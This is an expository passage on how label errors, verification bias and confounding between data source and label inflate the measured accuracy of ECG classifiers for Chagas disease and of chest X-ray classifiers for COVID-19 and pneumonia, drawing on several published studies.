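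A normal ECG might still contain a signal too subtle for a cardiologist to see. Reyna and colleagues cite studies that found changes in heart-rate variability, the small differences in timing between beats, in infected people with otherwise normal ECGs. But much of that work used recordings that ran for hours, and the organisers doubt that a classifier could reliably learn such patterns from the Challenge's short recordings.

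The share of infected people with heart damage varies between studies, so the measured performance of any test that depends on the damage varies too. Differences in the mix of severe and mild cases, called *spectrum differences*, also affect laboratory tests. Afonso and colleagues excluded studies that compared well-characterised cases with well-characterised healthy people, citing earlier research in which such designs overstated the diagnostic odds ratio threefold. This common measure of accuracy is the odds of a positive result in infected people divided by the odds in uninfected people.

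Jidling and colleagues provide the clearest example with ECGs. They trained a neural network on about 2.3 million ECGs from CODE, with self-reported labels, and on part of a much smaller set from SaMi-Trop, with antibody results. Half of each 32-recording training batch came from CODE and half from SaMi-Trop, so the few thousand SaMi-Trop recordings counted as much in training as the millions from CODE. They trained the network 15 times from different random starting points and averaged the outputs. They held out 30% of the SaMi-Trop recordings, plus twice as many from CODE, to decide when to stop training and where to set the cut-off between positive and negative. They then tested the averaged model on one ECG per person from REDS-II and ELSA-Brasil.

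| Test data | Cut-off | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC, only heart disease positive | Sensitivity, only heart disease positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out CODE and SaMi-Trop | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 | Not given | Not given |
| REDS-II | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Held-out CODE and SaMi-Trop | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.90 | Not given | Not given |
| ELSA-Brasil | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

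The researchers used the higher cut-off for ELSA-Brasil because screening should raise few false alarms. At that cut-off, the model flagged 10% of the people labelled negative in the held-out data but 24% of those in ELSA-Brasil. There, it flagged about 3,200 uninfected people and about 100 infected ones, so only 3% of the people it flagged had the infection, compared with 2% of the whole group.

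The AUC may differ between the two studies largely because about 43% of the infected people in REDS-II had Chagas heart disease, against 16% in ELSA-Brasil. The AUC over all infected people is a weighted average of the AUC for those with heart disease and the AUC for those without it. In REDS-II, 0.68 ≈ 0.43 × 0.82 + 0.57 × *x*, so *x*, the AUC for infected people without heart disease, is about 0.57. The same calculation gives 0.55 for ELSA-Brasil, so the network did only slightly better than chance on this group in both studies. These figures are rough because the published AUCs for heart disease count the other infected people as negatives. If heart disease had been as common in ELSA-Brasil as in REDS-II, the AUC there would have been about 0.65, so the mix of patients accounts for roughly two-thirds of the difference.

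Doctors usually diagnose Chagas heart disease partly from the ECG, so the high AUCs for heart disease may largely measure how well the network reproduces a cardiologist's reading. Such a network would still be useful where cardiologists are scarce, but the patients it finds are those whom antiparasitic drugs help least. PAHO suggests these drugs for infected adults without organ damage and against them for adults with such damage. Patients with heart damage can still benefit from treatment for heart failure and irregular rhythms.

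### The fall in the Challenge's scores

The same decline appeared when the organisers ran the teams' programs on the hidden data. The table shows TPR@5%, for which random ranking gives 0.05.

| Program | REDS-II, validation | REDS-II, test | SaMi-Trop 3 | ELSA-Brasil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median team | 0.279 | 0.275 | 0.236 | 0.100 |
| Winners | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.376 | 0.125 |
| Average of the ten best programs' outputs | Not given | 0.389 | 0.351 | 0.146 |
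| Classifier built on ECGFounder | Not given | 0.314 | 0.283 | 0.129 |
| Jidling and colleagues' network | Not given | 0.114 | 0.089 | 0.118 |

Reyna and colleagues attribute the low scores on ELSA-Brasil to its participants largely having no symptoms. This explanation fits this pattern, because scores fell less on SaMi-Trop 3, whose participants they describe as similar to those in REDS-II. They also note that ELSA-Brasil most resembles the population a national screening programme would test, so its low scores are probably the best guide to how the programs would perform in practice.

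A simple calculation shows how much the mix of patients could affect scores. If 43% of infected people have Chagas heart disease, as in REDS-II, a classifier that puts all of them in its top 5% and ranks the other infected people at random would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.05, or about 0.46. With ELSA-Brasil's 16%, it would score about 0.21. Its score would therefore fall by about 0.25 between the two studies, while the winners' scores fell by 0.34. This estimate assumes that the Challenge's test portion of REDS-II has the same share of heart disease as the full group that Jidling and colleagues counted.

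The organisers' analysis of ECGFounder, a network trained on a large ECG collection in the United States to recognise 150 general findings, also points to heart damage. They fed its outputs into a simple classifier for Chagas disease and calculated which findings contributed most. The rhythm of an electronic pacemaker, a markedly slow heartbeat and blocks in the heart's conduction system were among the most consistent contributors. People with a pacemaker already have a cardiologist, and few of them would be in the group that screening is meant to find.

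ELSA-Brasil's use of a single test could also have added to the fall. People with false positive labels would score like uninfected people, so only about 5% of them would reach the top 5%. But for false positives alone to lower the winners' score from 0.468 to 0.125, about four in five of ELSA-Brasil's positive labels would have to be wrong. That would leave about 50 infected people, and almost all of them would need to have Chagas heart disease, since 46 of the study's positives had it. False positives may well have lowered the scores, but they are unlikely to explain most of the drop.

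Tuning is another possible cause. Teams could submit up to ten entries in the official phase and see how each scored on validation data that came entirely from REDS-II, so they may have chosen programs that suited that study. Jidling and colleagues' network, which predates the competition, scored about the same on all three test sources, which fits this explanation. But the classifier built on ECGFounder declined in much the same way as the teams' entries, and it had no such feedback, as far as the organisers describe it. Jidling's network may instead have scored no better on REDS-II because the noise and filtering that the organisers added to the hidden recordings made it less accurate. Its AUC on REDS-II was 0.62 in their run, against 0.68 in the original study.

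Chance cannot explain the fall, although it does make the ranking of teams on ELSA-Brasil uncertain. With 280 infected people, a score of 0.125 has a margin of error of about 0.04 in either direction, a range that includes the scores of most of the ten best programs. AUCs on ELSA-Brasil have improved little, from 0.595 for Jidling and colleagues' network to an average of 0.598 for the ten best programs. On SaMi-Trop 3, the network reached 0.588 and the ten best programs averaged 0.774.

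### Who gets a test

The mix of patients in a dataset also depends on who gets a blood test. Researchers called back REDS-II blood donors both with and without antibodies. *Electrocardiographic Abnormalities in Trypanosoma cruzi Seropositive and Seronegative Former Blood Donors* reports that the 499 donors with antibodies and the 488 without were similar in age and sex. In ordinary care, by contrast, doctors tend to test people they already suspect of having the disease, and the same happens with PCR tests for COVID-19.

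*Verification bias* occurs when the decision to test depends on the result of the method being evaluated, and it can distort estimates of accuracy even if every label is correct. Suppose 40% of infected people and 10% of uninfected people have an abnormal ECG. A clinic tests everyone with an abnormal ECG but only one in ten of the others. Out of 1,000 infected people, it tests 400 with an abnormal ECG and 60 with a normal one, so the ECG appears to detect 87% of infections rather than 40%. Out of 1,000 uninfected people, it tests 100 with an abnormal ECG and 90 with a normal one, so the specificity appears to be 47% rather than 90%.

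Counting each tested person with a normal ECG ten times would correct the error, but only if someone recorded the rule for choosing whom to test and everyone had some chance of being chosen.

*Evaluation of strategies for the diagnosis of Chagas disease* (Santos, Taconeli and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to try the correction on real data. The researchers gave a finger-prick rapid test to 751 people in two municipalities in northern Minas Gerais, none of whom had an earlier diagnosis. Of the 52 who tested positive, 51 had laboratory serology, which confirmed 48. The researchers also invited every sixth person among the 699 who tested negative, and 109 had serology, which found antibodies in four.

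The study reports a sensitivity of 92%, based on 48 cases the rapid test detected and four it missed. But those four were found by checking only 109 of the 699 people who tested negative, and the researchers estimate that the test missed about 25 people in all. With 25 misses, the sensitivity is about 66%. This figure is uncertain, because four cases in 109 are compatible with anything from about 7 to 64 misses among the 699.

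It is also unclear whether all four people were infected. One had taken benznidazole, a drug that kills the parasite, one tested negative four months later, and one had only a weak antibody signal. The laboratory had followed Brazil's two-test rule, so all four would enter a dataset as confirmed positives.

Verification bias also limits what a screening programme can learn about its own classifier. In August 2024, 1,115 people came to a four-day heart-screening event in Feira de Santana, in the Brazilian state of Bahia. *Seroepidemiological survey and seropositivity rate for Trypanosoma cruzi infection* (de Jesus, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers selected people for antibody tests. They combined the output of an ECG classifier (cited to Jidling and colleagues) with ordinary ECG findings and three questions about infected relatives, exposure to the insects and wooden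 houses. They flagged 80 people and drew 41 others at random from those at low risk.

Of the 73 flagged people who gave blood, 13 (17.8%) had antibodies, compared with none of the 39 controls. If flagged people were no more likely than controls to have antibodies, the chance of all 13 positives being in the flagged group would be only about 1 in 400. These figures come from the body of the paper, which reports 112 people tested and 11.6% positive. The abstract reports 140 people tested and 8.5% positive.

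This result is weak evidence about the ECG classifier alone, because the flags also depended on the questions and on the ordinary ECG readings. De Jesus and colleagues attribute 22 false alarms to the classifier, all in people with an abnormal ECG. Ultrasound showed damage to the heart's main pumping chambers in only two of the 13 infected people. About ten of the 13 already knew they were infected, and four belonged to one family that had probably caught the parasite from contaminated açaí juice a few months earlier.

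The flags may also have missed many infections. None of the 39 controls tested positive, but the true rate among unflagged participants could still be as high as about 8%. At that rate, about 80 of the 1,035 people the organisers did not flag would have been infected, and the 13 infections they found would be about one in seven of those at the event. Testing several hundred unflagged participants would have narrowed this range considerably.

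## Labels assumed from place or time

At the heart-screening event in Feira de Santana, about 1,000 people went home without an antibody test, and the researchers did not guess at their status. Nobody tested the patients in PTB-XL either, yet their labels are all negative. An assumed label of this kind rests on a short argument:

- The disease is rare in this place.
- These patients come from this place.
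- Each of them can therefore have a negative label.

The conclusion is almost always true for PTB-XL, but it is wrong for people who caught the infection in one country and had their ECG in another.

### Infections that travel

The insects that spread Chagas disease in Latin America do not spread it in Europe, so nearly everyone infected in Germany brought the infection with them or caught it from their mother before birth. Blood transfusions can also transmit it. Britain has screened donated blood for the parasite since 1998, according to *Primary care and community-based screening for Chagas disease in London, United Kingdom*. Germany does not systematically screen donors from Latin America, and 14 of the 168 participants in *Knowledge, attitudes, behaviors, and serological status related to Chagas disease* had given blood in Germany. The same study cites an estimate of about 2,000 infected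 migrants in Germany (range 759 to 3,256), or roughly one in 41,000 of the country's 82 million people.

It is harder to check that the PTB-XL patients come from Germany. Wagner and colleagues replaced the names of the 51 recording sites with codes. About 71% of the ECG reports are in German, 28% in English and 1% in Swedish, so a few recordings may come from elsewhere. On the Challenge's web page, Reyna and colleagues give the location only as Europe. The data table has columns for age, sex, height and weight but none for birthplace or ancestry, so a patient's only recorded link to a place is having had an ECG at one of these sites.

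Screening studies show why birthplace matters. In the German study, one of the 56 migrants tested (1.8%) had antibodies. She was born in Argentina to an infected mother, and she had no symptoms and no sign of the disease on her ECG. If a hospital had added that ECG to an archive like PTB-XL, it would have been labeled negative, and no cardiologist could have spotted the mistake. With only 56 tests, the true rate among such migrants could be anywhere from below 0.1% to nearly 10%. Most participants lived in cities and more than half had university degrees, so they were probably at lower risk than many other migrants. Two small earlier German studies found infection in 2% of a Latin American group and 9% of a Bolivian one.

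In London, 14 of 523 people screened (2.7%) had confirmed infections. All 14 were among the 77 participants born in Bolivia (18%), and none were among the 155 born in Brazil. Bolivians made up 15% of the participants but only about 4% of London's Latin American population, so a sample matching that population would have given a rate of roughly 0.7%. A national average can therefore be badly wrong for one hospital. A clinic near a Bolivian community could have many more infected patients than a clinic across town, and both would be labeled "European" in a dataset.

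### How many PTB-XL labels could be wrong

These studies make it possible to put rough limits on the error. The table applies four assumptions to the 18,869 patients in PTB-XL.

| Assumption | Infected patients expected | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Infection is as common as in Germany as a whole (2,000 in 82 million) | 0.5 | 0.002% |
| The highest national estimate (3,256), and infected people are ten times as likely as others to be in the archive | 7.5 | 0.04% |
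| 1% of patients are Latin American migrants, and 1.8% of those are infected | 3.4 | 0.02% |
| 1% of patients are Latin American migrants, and 9% of those are infected | 17 | 0.09% |

The second row allows for infected people having more ECGs, because Chagas disease damages the heart. The 1% in the last two rows is a guess, and is probably too high for the early 1990s. The first row may also be too high, because the number of Latin American and Caribbean migrants in Europe has quadrupled since 1990. Even in the least favourable row, more than 99.9% of the patients are correctly labelled. If the expected number of infected patients is 0.5, the chance that PTB-XL contains none is about 60%. Assuming that every patient is uninfected would be less safe for ECGs recorded in Germany today.

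Negative labels based on self-reports are much less reliable. At the 0.8% error rate from the earlier worked example, CODE-15% would contain about 2,700 negatively labeled records from infected people.

### Correct labels with nothing to compare

These estimates support the organisers' description of the untested German patients' labels as "strong", at least for correctness. But the assumption behind these labels is easy to miss. The abstract of Reyna and colleagues' 2026 paper, for example, mentions only labels from patient reports and serological testing.

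Even with correct labels, a classifier can find infected people in a Brazilian clinic only if it learns how their ECGs differ from those of uninfected people in the same clinic. It can't learn this from PTB-XL, which has no known infected patients. A classifier trained only on PTB-XL could reach the lowest possible penalty by returning 0 for every recording.

German recordings can help only as stand-ins for uninfected Brazilians. For an ECG with features *x*, Bayes' rule gives

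odds of infection given x = [P(x | infected) / P(x | uninfected)] × odds of infection before the ECG.

PTB-XL can improve the estimate of P(x | uninfected), the share of uninfected people with a given ECG x, if uninfected people in Germany and Brazil have the same kinds of recordings. If the recordings differ in any way, such as in the patients' ages or the frequency of mains interference (50 Hz in Germany, 60 Hz in Brazil), the classifier will use the difference as evidence about infection.

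The best argument for including PTB-XL is that it has many patients with heart damage from causes other than Chagas disease. It has 1,626 recordings with left anterior fascicular block, a conduction fault that was among the most important findings in the organisers' analysis of ECGFounder. A classifier could learn from these that the fault often occurs without Chagas disease. But CODE-15% already has about 329,000 recordings with negative labels, all from Brazil, and many of those patients also have heart disease. PTB-XL adds less than 7% to that number, and it also adds the differences between German and Brazilian recordings. If a team trained only on SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL, those differences would separate the labels perfectly, but they wouldn't help on the hidden data because all of it is Brazilian.

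Teams could do well without the German recordings. Stenhede and Ranjbar, who came fifth, first trained their network to predict blood test results from ECGs in an American hospital database, then trained it on Brazilian data to detect Chagas disease.

### X-rays from before the pandemic

Researchers can also assume a label from the date. COVID-19 did not exist before late 2019, so a chest X-ray from 2015 cannot show it. This can be safer than assuming a label from the place, because nobody could have brought the disease from elsewhere. But it requires reliable dates, and hospitals often alter them to protect patients' privacy. Wagner and colleagues, for example, shifted the dates in PTB-XL by a random amount for each patient. Researchers therefore usually have to apply the label to a whole collection, based on the years its publishers give.

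In 2020, many research groups took their X-rays of people without COVID-19 from collections made before the pandemic. The most popular was ChestX-ray14, which has 112,120 images from 30,805 patients at one American hospital, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. For X-rays of people with COVID-19, the groups used images that volunteers had gathered from journal articles and websites. Every negative label from ChestX-ray14 was correct, and the groups reported excellent results for classifiers trained this way.

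DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated what such classifiers had learned. They rebuilt the typical training data as Dataset I. Dataset II was meant to be fairer, with positives and negatives from the same region of Spain, although the negatives came from an earlier period and from only one hospital. They trained a standard image network on each dataset and tested it on held-out images from the same dataset (internal) and on images from the other one (external). Dataset III had positives and negatives from the same hospitals and the same months. The study is also a chapter of DeGrave (2024), *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, which gives these results:

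| Training data | Source of positives | Source of negatives | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | GitHub-COVID: 408 images from articles and websites | ChestX-ray14: 112,120 images | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | BIMCV-COVID-19+: 1,596 images from several Spanish hospitals | PadChest: 96,270 images from one Spanish hospital | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| Dataset III | BIMCV-COVID-19+ | BIMCV-COVID-19−, same hospitals and period | Close to the external AUC | 0.80 |

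The network trained on Dataset I lost about half of its advantage over guessing when tested on images from new hospitals. Nine other network designs had the same problem. Training on Dataset III, which has about a twentieth as many images as Dataset II, gave a better external result.

### What the COVID-19 classifiers looked at

DeGrave and colleagues then made *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Others highlighted the letters technicians place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side, arrows added by journal authors, the edges of the image, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, and the shoulders. Radiologists do not normally look for COVID-19 in these areas outside the lungs.

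Saliency maps can be misleading, so the researchers also edited the images. When they pasted the side marker from a positive X-ray onto a negative one, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Pasting the negative image's marker onto the positive one lowered the estimated odds about 280-fold, though the network still classified the image as positive. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the estimated odds several hundredfold. For comparison, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, which had much smaller effects.

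When the researchers cropped the images to the central 75%, which removed the markers, and retrained the network, its external results did not improve. They suspect that the network used other differences as shortcuts instead.

Different definitions of COVID-19 in the two datasets could also have explained the drop in performance. Images from journal articles probably show severe and obvious disease, while the Spanish positives came from laboratory tests, so some of those patients may have had clear lungs. But performance still dropped when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

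Some shortcuts work in both datasets, so even the external AUCs may be too high. In both, COVID-19 was more common among the men than the women, and a network can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray with an AUC above 0.94 even at new hospitals. The direction of the X-ray beam could have helped only within a single dataset, because its link to COVID-19 was reversed in the other. The beam entered from the front in 58% of images from the positive source and 5% from the negative source in Dataset II, compared with 26% and 40% in Dataset I. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

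Later work supports that conclusion. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) trained one network on COVIDx, a public dataset pooled from several sources, and another on X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Michigan. The Michigan positives and negatives came from the same hospitals between March and October 2020, and all had laboratory test results. The COVIDx network scored an AUC of 1.00 internally but only 0.57 to 0.61 on three outside datasets. The Michigan network scored 0.78 internally and 0.75 to 0.79 on the same three datasets. Zhang and colleagues found that COVIDx's positive and negative images also differed in contrast and sharpness, which cropping out the markers would not fix.

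The AUC of 0.78 was a better guide than the AUC of 1.00 to how well a network could detect COVID-19 at a new hospital. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a systematic review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable models, and names shortcut learning as a major reason.

### Moving borders and borrowed controls

PTB-XL and the pre-pandemic X-rays are easy cases because the disease was almost or entirely absent. It is less clear where in the United States Chagas disease is absent. In their 2025 preprint, the organisers, Reyna and colleagues, list the country among those where the disease is endemic. In their 2026 paper, they say more cautiously that migration brought the disease to the United States and that some people have caught it there. They cite a 2025 article whose title calls it endemic in the country.

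A researcher who labelled every patient in an American ECG archive negative would therefore have to consider the state, the year and the patients' birthplaces. The labels could also become less trustworthy after the dataset's release. Because the infection can stay silent for so long, researchers may discover that people are catching it in a county years after infected patients had their ECGs there.

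Tuberculosis raises a similar problem, because it occurs in every country. Borrowing X-rays of healthy people from a country with few cases would probably bring in only a few mislabelled patients, and a radiologist could look for many of them by rereading the images. But rereading would not remove differences between hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues list a 2017 tuberculosis study by Lakhani and Sundaram among earlier work that combined data from sources linked to disease status.

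Assumed negatives are most likely to be correct when they come from places far from the disease, but the patients and machines in those places also differ most from those in the clinics that will use the classifier. Suppose that researchers instead labelled all untested patients from a Brazilian clinic negative, and that 2% of the clinic's patients were infected. About 2% of the labels would be wrong, some 800 times the share in the first row of the PTB-XL table. But if the known positives came from the same clinic, both groups would have the same machines, mains supply and other common causes of heart disease. If the mislabelled patients were typical of the clinic's infected patients, the errors would not change the ranking of ECGs, for the same reason that random errors in self-reports do not. The clinic's labels would then be better for training, despite being less accurate.

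## When the label and the data source coincide

Every SaMi-Trop recording in the Challenge has a positive label, and every PTB-XL recording has a negative one. Almost all of these labels are correct. But anyone who knows which of the two collections a recording came from also knows its label, without looking at the heart trace. *Label-source coupling* means that you can infer much or all about a record's label from its source. Dong, Bao and colleagues use the term in *Domain-Adversarial Pretrained Encoder for ECG-Based Chagas Disease Screening* and consider the coupling a primary confounder in the Challenge data, meaning a factor that a classifier can mistake for the disease.

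The label and the data source can be coupled to different degrees. If 2% of patients have the disease at each of two hospitals, the label and the hospital are not coupled, because knowing the hospital doesn't help predict the label. If a third of patients have the disease at one hospital and 1% at the other, the hospital is a useful clue. Coupling is total when a dataset contains both positives and negatives but each source is a *single-class source*, meaning all its records have the same label.

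Label error is a separate problem from coupling between label and source. A blood test can reveal one patient's wrong label, but coupling is a property of the whole collection. If tests of all 18,869 PTB-XL patients found no infections, the German labels would be free of error, but the label would still match the source exactly when PTB-XL is combined with SaMi-Trop. Conversely, data from a single Brazilian clinic that relied on self-reports might contain many wrong labels but no coupling, because all the records would come from one source.

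For a recording *x* from a source *s*, Bayes' rule separates the two kinds of evidence a classifier can use:

odds of a positive label = odds of a positive label in s × [P(x | positive, s) / P(x | negative, s)].

The ratio in brackets compares positive and negative patients from the same source, which is the comparison a clinic needs. The odds in *s* depend only on where the recording was made. A classifier that can recognise the source will reduce its training loss by learning both the ratio and the odds. If every patient in a source has the same label, the odds are zero or infinite, and the ratio is undefined because there are no patients with the other label to compare.

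A model can easily recognise which source an ECG came from. Reyna and colleagues converted recordings from all six Challenge sources to the same sampling rate and scale, then trained a simple classifier on their frequency content. It usually identified the right source, though it sometimes confused REDS-II and SaMi-Trop 3. Dupont and Povinelli found in *On Spurious Features When Predicting Chagas* that mains-electricity frequencies alone predict the Chagas label better than chance.

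### Ranking recordings without reading them

A *source-only baseline*, a predictor given only each record's source, measures how closely label and source are coupled in a dataset. For the Challenge training set, the best such baseline ranks all SaMi-Trop recordings first, then all CODE-15% recordings, then all PTB-XL recordings, with ties within each source.

Together, the three datasets have about 8,075 positives, with about 6,444 from CODE-15% (1.92% of 335,621) and 1,631 from SaMi-Trop. They have about 350,956 negatives, with about 329,177 from CODE-15% and 21,779 from PTB-XL. The AUC counts a tie between a positive and a negative as half.

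| Positive recording from | Negative recording from | Share of pairs | Chance that the positive ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaMi-Trop | CODE-15% or PTB-XL | 0.202 | 1 |
| CODE-15% | PTB-XL | 0.050 | 1 |
| CODE-15% | CODE-15% | 0.749 | 0.5 |

The AUC is therefore 0.202 + 0.050 + 0.374, or about 0.63.

For TPR@5%, the top 5% of the 359,031 training recordings is 17,951 recordings. The baseline ranks the 1,631 SaMi-Trop recordings first, and all of them are positive. It fills the remaining 16,320 places with randomly chosen CODE-15% recordings, of which 1.92%, or about 313, are positive. It therefore finds about 1,944 of the 8,075 positives and scores 0.24, against 0.05 for random ranking. A team that saw 0.24 on its own held-out recordings could easily believe it had found signs of Chagas disease. The two teams that shared tenth place in the Challenge scored 0.238 on the hidden test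 data.

The same calculation for other combinations shows how much the choice of sources matters.

| Training sources | Positives | Negatives | Source-only AUC | Source-only TPR@5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODE-15% | 6,444 | 329,177 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| CODE-15% and PTB-XL | 6,444 | 350,956 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| SaMi-Trop and CODE-15% | 8,075 | 329,177 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| All three | 8,075 | 350,956 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
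| SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL | 1,631 | 21,779 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

With SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL alone, the baseline separates positive and negative recordings perfectly. Its TPR@5% is only 0.72 because 7% of the recordings are positive, so they can't all fit in the top 5%.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

Researchers had seen the problem in chest X-rays seven years before the Challenge. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 images from three American hospital systems. The pneumonia label was positive for 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and 1.0% from a network in Indiana. COVID-19 researchers later used the NIH images as negatives.

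Differences between the patients explain part of the gap between the hospitals. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, whereas Indiana's patients were all outpatients. The labels also contributed, because Mount Sinai's came from a program that read radiologists' reports and counted pneumonia as present when the radiologist had raised it only as a possibility.

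A network trained to identify the hospital system was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. A pneumonia network could therefore use the hospital as evidence, since the odds of pneumonia were about 43 times as high for a Mount Sinai image as for an NIH image. The researchers compared their networks with a rule that ranked images only by the pneumonia prevalence at their hospital, and the table gives the AUCs.

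| Trained on | Tested on Mount Sinai and NIH together | Mount Sinai only | NIH only | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |
| Hospital prevalence, no image | 0.861 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The network trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test images, but inside each hospital it did about as well as a network trained there alone. The gain came from comparing pneumonia images from one hospital with pneumonia-free images from the other, where recognising the hospital is usually enough to rank the images correctly. At Indiana its AUC fell to 0.815, which was still the highest of the three networks. Pooling may therefore have helped a little, although Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images and the confidence intervals overlap. A hospital might have been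 misled by taking the pooled AUC as a forecast of the network's performance on its own patients.

Zech and colleagues then varied the coupling between hospital and pneumonia. They built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of each set overall, and changed only the split of cases between the hospitals. The column for sorting by hospital is calculated from the prevalences in each set.

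| Prevalence at Mount Sinai / NIH | Sorting by hospital, AUC | Network on both hospitals, AUC | Network on Indiana, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the coupling grew stronger, the network scored higher on data from its own hospitals and tended to score lower on data from Indiana. Differences in the amount of data or in overall prevalence can't explain this pattern. The Indiana figures are again imprecise, and the interval for 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730.

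Unequal prevalence is common in medical data, so it matters how often it does harm. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on four public chest X-ray collections and nine labels. They compared networks trained on one hospital's data with networks trained on data from that hospital and a second, and tested both on both hospitals. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among four groups of test images divided by hospital and label. Adding the second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test included images from that hospital.

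In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose for images that could be classified correctly by guessing from the hospital, such as images of diseased patients from the hospital with more disease, and fell for the others. This is the pattern expected if the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. However, accuracy also depends on the cut-off applied to a network's outputs, and adding a hospital with few cases can lower those outputs for every image, which may explain some of the falls instead.

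Adding data from a second hospital almost always helped with an enlarged heart, which is easier for a network to detect, but often hurt with pneumonia. Chagas infection is probably closer to pneumonia in this respect, because it often leaves no visible mark on the ECG.

### The most reliable labels made the worst pair

The weak labels in CODE-15% gave Challenge teams a reason to deliberately choose training data in which label and source coincide completely. Dong and colleagues left out CODE-15% because its labels are self-reported, and trained on SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL. Singstad, Eidheim and colleagues, who competed as Cha-Cha-Chagas, had the same concern in *Evaluating Auxiliary Pretraining and Fine-Tuning Across Heterogeneous Datasets*. They planned to use CODE-15% only to teach the network general ECG reading, then teach it about Chagas disease from the two collections with "strong" labels.

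The network first learned to predict age, sex and six heart findings from CODE-15% recordings. The researchers then froze its layers, replaced the last one with a single new output, and trained only that output on SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network from scratch on the Chagas label, using different combinations of sources. Every training batch had equal numbers of positives and negatives. They cut all recordings to seven seconds, the length of the shortest, because padding short SaMi-Trop recordings with zeros would have marked them as positive. The scores on hidden validation data, which came entirely from REDS-II, were:

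| Training | AUC on held-out training data | Hidden validation score |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on CODE-15%, then SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL | 0.69 | 0.040 |
| SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL | Not given | 0.066 |
| CODE-15% | Not given | 0.143 |
| SaMi-Trop and CODE-15% | 0.81 | 0.316 |

Random ranking scores 0.05 on average, but it would often score from about 0.03 to 0.07 because the hidden validation set contains only about 640 different negative recordings, copied many times. Both runs that learned the Chagas label from SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL fall in that range, and the difference between them means little. Training on CODE-15% alone did clearly better, although its labels are unconfirmed.

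A simple explanation is that the label coincides with the data source. Once a network can tell the Brazilian recordings from the German ones, its training loss is close to zero, so further training changes it very little, whether or not it has learned anything about conduction faults. Everyone in REDS-II is Brazilian, so the difference the network learned is either absent or follows the noise and filters that the organisers applied at random, which are unrelated to infection.

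Once CODE-15% is added, a network that scored every Brazilian recording as positive would be wrong about some 329,000 of them. To lower the penalty further, it has to distinguish positive from negative recordings within the Brazilian data. SaMi-Trop is still a single-class source in that mixture, yet adding it to CODE-15% more than doubled the hidden score. Both collections come from Minas Gerais, which probably makes their recordings harder to tell apart than Brazilian and German ones, and SaMi-Trop adds 1,631 confirmed cases. PTB-XL isn't necessarily harmful in a larger mixture either, since Van Santvliet and colleagues trained the winning entry on all three sources.

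Singstad and colleagues think training on SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL probably taught their network to act as "a dataset classifier rather than a Chagas classifier". Their results are consistent with this but can't confirm it, because the training sets they compared differed in several ways besides the link between label and source. SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL together have 23,410 recordings, while SaMi-Trop and CODE-15% have 337,252 and five times as many positives. A fairer comparison would train on SaMi-Trop with 21,779 negatives from CODE-15%, keeping the size and the confirmed positives the same and replacing only PTB-XL's German controls.

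The researchers also suggest that the worst run did poorly because its frozen layers, trained on age, sex and general heart findings, may not have extracted what Chagas detection needs. Freezing alone is unlikely to cause such a poor result, because Reyna and colleagues built a classifier on a frozen ECGFounder and it did well on REDS-II. But ECGFounder had learned from far more recordings and findings.

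The held-out AUC of 0.69 in that run is also hard to reconcile with a network that recognises datasets. Such a network should have scored close to 1 if the held-out recordings came from SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL, but the paper does not state their sources. Coupling is the most natural explanation for the failure of the network trained from scratch on the pair, but there is no held-out score to show whether that network performed very well locally before it failed.

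Dong and colleagues showed that training on SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL does not always lead to chance performance. They started with a network pretrained on more than 170,000 ECGs, split each source into normal and abnormal recordings, and used adversarial training, which penalises a network for keeping information about the source. They scored 0.270 on the hidden validation data and 0.173 on the test data. Their local score of 0.824 is above the 0.72 maximum for the full set of recordings from the two datasets, so they must have scored a different mixture or calculated the score differently.

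### Why a random split hides the problem

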